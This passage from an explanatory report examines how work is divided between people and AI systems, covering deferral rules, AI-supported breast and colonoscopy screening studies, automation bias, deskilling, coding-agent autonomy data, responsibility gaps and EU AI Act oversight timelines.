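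The confidence scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to allow much better results. The AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement among people, where guessing scores 0.5. Rescaling the scores improved calibration but didn't consistently make them better at identifying errors.

Confident mistakes were a particular problem for the consistency rule. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people got right, and the rule kept Sonnet's answer in all of them. A trained rule for Gemini avoided bad switches by always choosing Gemini's answer, so it missed every human correction.

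The researchers also had a language model decide from the text of each question alone whether to send it to people or the AI. They told it to send careful, mechanical tasks to people and formal reasoning to the AI. When they added examples to its instructions, it changed its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles because it now described them as the other kind of task.

The direction of a disagreement may be a better signal. In one group of household tasks, people refused 63 that Sonnet accepted, counting only tasks that one of them judged correctly. People were right about 48 of these, which were unsafe, and Sonnet was right about the other 15. Refusing every task that people refused would have caught most of Sonnet's dangerous mistakes, but it would also have led to some unnecessary refusals. This pattern was found only afterwards, on one set of questions, and the rule saves no work because it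 needs a human answer to every question.

### How help can reduce the opportunity

Shi and colleagues also tried helping people before they answered. In one method, Sonnet offered three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without showing its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

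| People's accuracy | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet: all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Three answers from Sonnet: questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini: all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini: questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes, but overall accuracy hardly changed because they did better on the questions it got right. With three answers from Sonnet, the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7% (0.347 × 20.6%), which lowers the ceiling for a perfect routing rule from 78% to about 72%.

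People offered a list of alternatives still tended to pick the AI's first choice, even though they weren't told which answer it was. On a test of deception, when that choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Gemini's smaller questions left people little to do. On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers.

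In one case, people had to choose the better of two replies to a question about music and hormones. The replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had seen. All three people without AI help preferred that reply, as the original user had. The AI described the film question as out of place, and all six people who had its help chose the other reply. Neither the people nor the AI saw the earlier conversation, which might have explained the film question.

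The researchers did not randomly assign people to the different kinds of help, so some of the differences may come from who took part. But the drop on questions the AI got wrong is large and consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that people followed wrong verdicts when they saw the AI's reasoning.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

Breast screening offers evidence from real use. In some European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. This takes a lot of work, most of it on mammograms from women who don't have cancer. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or a procedure in which an AI scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read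 those that scored 10.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that about 90% of the examinations each went to a single radiologist. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the procedure found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The rate of false positives did not rise.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000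 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The difference, roughly 82 cancers against 93, could easily be due to chance. The trial met its aim of showing that the AI procedure was not meaningfully worse, but it did not establish the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline.

In MASAI, radiologists with the AI found more cancers with much less work than radiologists without it. The trial had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, so it can't show complementarity. It also can't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work, because the AI highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists as well (The ASCO Post, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*).

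PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, found a similar benefit in routine use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, with no increase in the share of women called back for more tests. The radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so they may have used it for different women or on days when they read differently. MASAI avoided this problem by assigning women at random, so it is the stronger evidence even though PRAIM was larger.

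There is better evidence on whether radiologists and AI miss different cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. Working alone, the AI found 54.1% of cancers, while the first radiologist to read each mammogram found 43.7%, with slightly fewer false alarms. The AI also detected a quarter of the interval cancers, which the original screening had missed. When the AI replaced the second radiologist in a simulation, the number of cancers found rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%.

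### Suspicion and uncertainty

MASAI sent mammograms for a second reading when the AI considered cancer likely, whether or not the AI was sure. The deferral rules described earlier send cases to people when the model is unsure. For a few invented probabilities, the two approaches would work like this:

| AI's probability of cancer | Routing by suspicion | Routing by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No extra reading | AI's answer stands |
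| 50% | Extra reading | Radiologist decides |
| 97% | Extra reading | AI's answer stands |

Sending the most suspicious cases for a second reading makes sense when a disease is rare and missing it can do serious harm. An interim analysis of MASAI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. Even if all of those cancers had been among the tenth of women with the highest scores, only about 6% of that group would have had cancer. A second reading is still worthwhile, for the same reason that an engineer should see an alert with a 3% chance of being an attack.

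But a suspicion score doesn't show whose answer to use. If the AI fails to recognise a tumour, it gives the mammogram a low score, and the woman gets less human attention than she would under double reading. In MASAI, one radiologist still read such mammograms. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian proposal in which a radiologist would read only the mammograms that the AI rates high-risk. On 30,724 past examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A radiologist could have caught those cancers, so they belong to the opportunity in Shi and colleagues' sense, which is lost under this rule in order to save work.

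A study presented in Chicago in late 2026 divided the work according to the AI's uncertainty. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the study's AI, which puts each mammogram in one of three zones. In two, radiologists can rely on its finding that cancer is present or absent. In the third, the AI is uncertain and advises them to use their own judgment. Radiologists with this guidance found 95% of cancers (93% in the article's summary), compared with 73.3% with a standard AI and 61.7% unaided.

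These very large differences probably don't carry over to ordinary screening. When unaided radiologists judged a mammogram clear, they were right only 66.4% of the time, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than a screening programme would. The study found no significant difference in false alarms or in the overall ability to tell women with cancer from those without. Radiologists may simply have become more willing to report cancer, with a rise in false alarms that the study was too small to detect. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger studies with more varied groups of women.

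The thresholds between such zones can fail in a new setting, as the one for children's pneumonia did. When the NHS researchers ran Google's system live at 12 sites, without letting it affect women's care, the cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the system's threshold.

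## Over-reliance, under-reliance and loss of skill

A hospital can recalibrate an AI's threshold when its patients change, but it has less control over how its doctors use the AI's answers. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes how doctors can endanger patients by following wrong recommendations, which is called over-reliance, or by dismissing right ones, which is called under-reliance.

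Suppose the payment service's monitor suggests a cause for each of 100 alerts, and 80 of its suggestions are right. An engineer accepts or rejects each one:

| | Engineer accepts | Engineer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right (80)** | 72 | 8 (under-reliance) |
| **AI wrong (20)** | 12 (over-reliance) | 8 |

over-reliance rate = 12/20 = 60%

under-reliance rate = 8/80 = 10%

Reliance is appropriate in the other two cells. If the engineer finds the real cause whenever they reject a wrong suggestion, they get 72 + 8 = 80 alerts right, the same number as the AI alone.

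The overall acceptance rate, here 84%, is a poor measure of how well someone relies on the AI. An engineer who accepted all 80 right suggestions and only 4 wrong ones would also have accepted 84%, but been right about 96 alerts.

In everyday work, nobody knows in advance which suggestions are wrong. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes planting known errors among the cases and measuring how often reviewers catch them. This measures over-reliance directly, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

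### Why accepting advice can be sensible

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality notes that it is a particular risk under time pressure or a heavy workload. Hospitals often introduce AI to save clinicians effort, and clinicians may save it by checking the AI's output less carefully.

This can be a reasonable trade. Suppose it takes the engineer 10 minutes to check a suggestion, checking always reveals a mistake, and acting on a wrong suggestion wastes an hour:

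AI right 95% of the time: expected loss from accepting = 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes

AI right 75% of the time: expected loss from accepting = 0.25 × 60 = 15 minutes

With the better AI, the engineer saves time by accepting every suggestion, even though their over-reliance rate is then 100%. With the worse one, they should check its suggestions. But an engineer who has stopped checking may not find out that the AI has got worse. The calculation also leaves out who is harmed by errors, since a doctor who skips a check saves their own time but puts the patient at risk.

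Telling people an AI's overall accuracy may not be enough to help them use it well. Wang discusses an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions, but describing its record on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. An engineer could use such a record to decide where to spend those 10 minutes.

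### How each arrangement invites its own error

A person who asks an AI for an explanation may accept a fluent but wrong one. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers and saw either no reasoning from an AI, a brief version or an extensive one. Seeing the reasoning made them trust the AI more but rely less on knowledge that only they had. An engineer who knows that the shop changed its banking software that morning might likewise forget this after reading a well-written explanation that the database is at fault.

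When an AI sorts cases for people to interpret, its labels can affect how they read the evidence. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes experiments in which an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Doctors gave those patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them, even when it helped no one.

The doctors' choices may have helped hide the mistake. Suppose half of all patients recover with or without treatment, and a doctor treats 40 of 50 "sensitive" patients but only 20 of 50 others. About 20 treated patients in the first group will recover, and about 10 in the second. A doctor who counts these recoveries and forgets the untreated patients who also got better will think the AI was right.

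A person who receives only flagged cases may also assume that the rest are sound. If the monitor closes 9,000 alerts, passes on 30 and is wrong about 0.5% of those it closed, 45 real faults go unnoticed. Letting the monitor close alerts that nobody checks is a form of over-reliance, and someone has to reopen a sample of them to measure it. The clinicians who missed more diagnoses after an AI abstained may have similarly assumed that an abstention meant there was nothing to find.

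### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI malfunctions. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI.

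The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers themselves. The edited answers were correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last set, the researchers also paired each recording with a picture of a different one, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

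Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of those unaided answers did not fall significantly. From the second set onwards, people with the AI's advice did worse than people without it.

Both over-reliance and under-reliance appear in these figures. In the first set, the AI made one mistake in ten and participants made about 1.9. At most one of theirs can have come from following the AI's mistake, so they must have rejected at least a tenth of its right answers. In the last set, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake participants made matched the AI's answer. The over-reliance rate was therefore 42%, although participants would have made some of those mistakes without the AI.

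Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly, 37.5% said they had noticed a change in the system. Participants who answered before seeing the advice became less confident in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

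People notice errors more readily in some other tasks. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants warned that the AI could make mistakes reported detecting errors, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. But it is easier to notice that an AI makes mistakes than to notice that it has started making more.

The heart-sound experiment can't show how doctors would handle a subtler failure in a clinic, where they would have more information about the patient but also less time and more distractions. The AI's decline always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures coincided with its complete failure, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the order, the pictures and the failure.

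### Asking for a first judgement

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make them think about the case for themselves. It didn't improve performance here. In the last set, participants who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. The difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is only weak evidence that answering first lowered scores.

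Schlicker and colleagues had expected a first judgement to help. They cite experiments by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) and by de Jong and colleagues (2025) in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance. De Jong and colleagues used partial explanations, which give people something to reason about. The heart-sound AI gave only the label "normal" or "abnormal", so participants who disagreed with it had to decide whether to trust it or themselves without any reasons to examine. Making a first judgement may protect people from being influenced too early, but it won't help much if they think the AI is better than they are.

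First judgements could still be useful to a hospital that records them. Suppose doctors alone are right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right on a share r of cases with two possible answers, they will agree on:

0.75r + 0.25(1 − r)

| AI's accuracy | Agreement with doctors' first answers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 70% |
| 60% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 25% |

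A hospital could detect this fall in agreement across hundreds of cases even if no individual doctor noticed it. It would then have to find out whether the AI, the doctors or the patients had changed. Schlicker and colleagues also argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to spot malfunctions at scale.

### Do people defer to AI in particular?

The heart-sound experiment had no group that received the same wrong advice from a person. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made that comparison with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. They then gave their own mark.

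The table shows how far the teachers' marks were from the fair mark, on average:

| | Mark attributed to a colleague | Mark attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fair mark 8, so 5 is too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Fair mark 2, so 5 is too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the remaining error by 22% after adjustment for differences between the teachers. The raw averages differed by about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the difference between the labels could easily be due to chance.

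Most of the remaining error would have occurred without the AI label. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark were still 1.4 points from the fair mark. Without that group, researchers might have attributed all 1.6 points to automation bias.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the AI label's effect to teachers seeing the AI as capable and responsible, though they treat this explanation as suggestive. It is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both versions. The researchers also collected these ratings after the teachers had given their marks.

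The experiment isolates the effect of the label well, but each teacher marked only one exercise and had a list that made the mistake easy to find. In ordinary marking, the right mark is less obvious, which might lead teachers to rely on the AI more or to think harder.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

People need to know a subject to catch an AI's mistakes in it, and using AI can affect how much they learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the effect on learning with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. It was based on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

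According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more by fixing those errors.

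The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegated all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
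| Asked a few questions, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Programmers who asked the AI only conceptual questions did about as well as those without AI, and much better than those who delegated to it, who had the lowest score. But using an AI to explain a fault isn't necessarily like asking it conceptual questions. An engineer who pastes in an error message, applies the suggested repair and moves on is closer to the programmers who delegated.

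Because Shen and Tamkin assigned access to the AI at random, the experiment is good evidence that access reduced learning in this setting. It can't show that asking conceptual questions protected participants' learning, since they chose how to use the AI and the groups were very small. More curious or capable programmers may have been more likely to ask such questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the experiment measured what people failed to learn in an hour, not whether they lost existing skills or would be worse at their jobs later.

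*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a study by Contractor and Reves in which people who used AI to seek explanations did as well or better without it afterwards, and also worked more efficiently. The paper argues that convincing evidence of harm would show unassisted performance falling as delegation rises, at several sites and backed by experiments.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

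Evidence on the loss of existing skills comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After introducing an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, the centres used it on some days and not on others.

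| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

When doctors worked without the AI, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before its introduction. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without the AI. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI.

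The patients or working conditions may also have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. The doctors' own searching may have declined by more than the AI could make up for, or something else may have lowered the rate, and a before-and-after comparison can't show which. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so the effect on patients is uncertain too.

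Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The figures show how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 mm across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
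| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. The experienced doctors' results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. The less experienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice by the last period, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and several of them performed few examinations after the AI was removed.

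The studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors worked without the AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have searched less carefully but kept the ability to search well.

Even a temporary decline matters if people have to take over when the AI fails. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that losing routine skills looks harmless only if AI is always available and reliable. In the human-as-interpreter arrangement, the engineer gets less practice with ordinary faults because the monitor handles them. Working without AI on some days may not prevent the loss of skill, since the Polish doctors were already doing that and their detection rate fell most on those days. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy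 studies, told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

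## Who controls the process and who answers for it

A doctor or engineer who is out of practice may still have to take over when an AI fails, and then explain the result. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much control they had, meaning their power to decide what gets examined, change the outcome and stop the process. Accountability, which is separate from control, means that an identifiable person or organisation has to justify the outcome and bear its consequences.

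### Who sets the agenda

An engineer who asks an AI why payments are failing chooses the subject and can ignore the answer, but learns only about what they ask. The AI might explain a slow card check very well without revealing that another program is charging some customers twice. The engineer also does not control how the AI investigates the question. In the shopping-cart failure described earlier, the agent chose all 31 of its database queries itself.

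The monitor's alerts determine which problems an engineer is asked to interpret. These may include problems the engineer would never have asked about, but the engineer can't question an alert they never receive. Whoever chooses the monitor's threshold therefore has more control over what gets examined than the engineer does. That may be a manager or the company that sold the monitor, and the engineer on shift may not know the setting.

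### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a monitor receives 10,000 cases, flags 1,000 for people and settles the rest itself. It is right on 97% of the cases it settles, and people are right on 75% of the flagged ones, which are harder:

errors nobody looked at = 9,000 × 0.03 = 270

errors made by people = 1,000 × 0.25 = 250

Overall accuracy is 94.8%, but 270 of the errors, more than half, are in cases that no person saw. These errors would remain even if people judged every flagged case correctly.

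A manager can give people more control by lowering the threshold for flagging a case. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that both the AI and people do better on cases where the AI is more certain.

| Cases flagged | Errors nobody looked at | Errors made by people | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 420 | 150 | 570 |
| 1,000 | 270 | 250 | 520 |
| 2,000 | 150 | 400 | 550 |

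If the number of flagged cases rises from 1,000 to 2,000, people handle another 1,000 cases and make 150 mistakes on them, where the AI would have made 120. Their workload doubles and total errors rise by 30, though far fewer errors go unseen. More human control can therefore reduce accuracy, and a manager has to decide whether control or accuracy matters more.

Changing the threshold still shows people only the cases the AI doubts most. To find its confident mistakes, someone has to check a random sample of the cases it settled. If they check 500 of the 9,000, they should find about 15 errors and miss about 255. This is an inefficient way to correct errors, but it lets them estimate the error rate at about 3%, give or take 1.5 points, or roughly 135 to 405 errors among the 9,000 cases. Without such a check, nobody would know that the AI was right 97% of the time, or notice if it got worse.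 If its error rate doubled, the sample would contain about 30 errors. A sample of 50 would be much less useful, since it would contain no errors about one time in five.

If auditors wrongly dispute 5% of the AI's right answers, they will report about 24 false errors alongside the 15 real ones, so a second person should check each disputed case. The audit adds about 500 reviews, half as many as flagging another 1,000 cases would. It also gives people some control over which cases get reviewed, because they can sample certain cases more heavily, such as alerts that might be attacks. They must then allow for this when estimating the overall error rate.

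### Leaving people the hardest cases

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what can happen when a machine handles the easy cases. In industrial plants and aircraft, designers who thought operators unreliable automated as much as they could. Operators were left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which could be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them.

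Automating the easy tasks can make the remaining ones more difficult. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has no time for this and must act on very little information. Fitts and his co-authors gave much the same warning about air traffic control in 1951.

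Asking the same person to supervise the machine doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge notes that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than an operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer decides faster and considers more factors, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. People also can't watch a screen for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, so plants use automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what to look for.

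Bainbridge suggests that operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wants training to teach general strategies instead of set responses to particular failures. She also recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she thinks the computer should work in a way and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. At the payment service, the random audit would provide some of this manual practice, because most of the 500 sampled cases would be ordinary.

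Her argument applies most strongly where people rarely intervene. She notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience thinking about the process. An engineer who interprets 1,000 flagged cases is therefore better prepared than one who takes over twice a year, although all that experience is with unusual cases.

### When coding agents stop to ask

Coding agents combine the two arrangements, since the user sets the task and the agent chooses when to return a decision to the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how this worked in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026.

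Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users.

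Anthropic suggests that users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. They would then control the work less by approving actions and more by intervening. But experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would need more correction no matter how they supervised the work.

The most common reasons for stopping were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
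|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
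| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied context or corrections that Claude hadn't stopped to ask for, presumably often because it didn't realise it needed them. Asking when unsure can't catch this kind of mistake. Even when Claude lets the user choose between approaches, it draws up the list, which may not include the best one.

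The data don't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its questions may have been unnecessary. Claude also classified the reasons in the table. Most of the work was programming, where users can test the result by running it, so doctors or lawyers might supervise an agent quite differently.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each one is less practical and the agent has more opportunities to go wrong. People may therefore exercise the least control over these tasks.

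### The responsibility gap

If one of the 270 unseen errors costs a customer money, the customer will want someone to answer for it. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that with learning machines there may be nobody it is fair to hold responsible.

Matthias starts from the idea that responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. Operators normally learn what to expect from a machine's instructions, so control and responsibility pass to them from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns while in use can behave in ways that neither the operator nor the manufacturer could predict. His example is a lift that adapts to traffic in a building and leaves an executive waiting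 on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that they miss an important meeting.

Matthias argues that we can't always have an expert check every result and accept responsibility for it, since people often build such machines because experts are unavailable. One example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Having a human interpret the uncertain cases provides an expert for only 1,000 of the 10,000 cases. When the AI is an explanatory tool, a person can consider every case. But an engineer who accepts a convincing false explanation doesn't know the relevant facts, so on Matthias's account they may still not be fully responsible.

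Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. Many classifiers stop learning before anyone relies on them, so their developers can measure how often they make mistakes. Matthias rejects appeals to such error rates because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors, but this seems too quick. A manager who has audited the monitor can expect about 270 errors without knowing which cases will go wrong, and others can reasonably ask the manager to justify accepting them. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without adequate warnings. In both cases, a person can answer for an earlier decision even if nobody could have predicted the error.

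### Control from a distance

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a way to avoid such gaps, developed mainly for autonomous weapons. They argue that a person can be present without having meaningful control, for instance if their only job is to press a button when a light comes on. People can also control a system from a distance by designing it and deciding where to use it.

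They set two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They illustrate a failure of tracking with a classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its pictures but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A counterfactual test that changes the background but not the animal can reveal this kind of failure. A monitor that classifies a new wallet error as "bank offline" because the wording looks familiar fails in much the same way, as does an explanatory tool that names whichever component usually breaks.

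The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets the condition, so a responsibility gap remains.

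The same thing could happen at the payment service. The seller might know that the monitor can't recognise errors from new payment methods but expect the shop to watch for them. The shop's manager might accept responsibility for failures while believing that the monitor flags anything unfamiliar. To prevent this, the seller has to explain the limit in a way the manager understands before the shop adds the wallet. When an engineer uses an AI as an explanatory tool, the engineer is the obvious person to meet the condition. But they need to know when the AI's explanations are likely to be wrong, and accepting responsibility doesn't give them that knowledge.

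These conditions don't guarantee good decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad aims, in which case the people behind it are responsible. The theory also leaves open whose reasons should count. A shop may want its fraud screen to refuse every doubtful order, while customers want it to refuse only fraudulent ones.

### Blaming the nearest person

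Even when several people share control, the public may blame the one closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In this case, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Someone had also left backup valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. Operators had to infer the reactor's water level from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and turned off the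 emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but points out that designers had given them misleading information. Managers had also known about trouble with the pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running.

The human-as-interpreter arrangement could easily produce the same pattern. In the 10,000-case example, each of the 250 errors on flagged cases has a person's name on it, but none of the 270 errors that the monitor made alone does. An investigator who compared people's 75% accuracy with the monitor's 97% might blame the people, even though they had the harder cases. When the AI is an explanatory tool, the engineer who approved the repair may be blamed even if the AI left out the log line that would have shown its explanation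 was wrong.

Elish's cases show how this can happen after famous accidents, but not how often it does. Operators can still deserve some blame. An engineer who ignores clear evidence should answer for it, provided they had enough time to read the evidence and the authority to act on it.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act deals with this problem mainly through rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

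None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Taking measures to support staff's AI literacy | Applies |
| Oversight of standalone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
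| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| GDPR rules on automated decisions | Apply since May 2018 |

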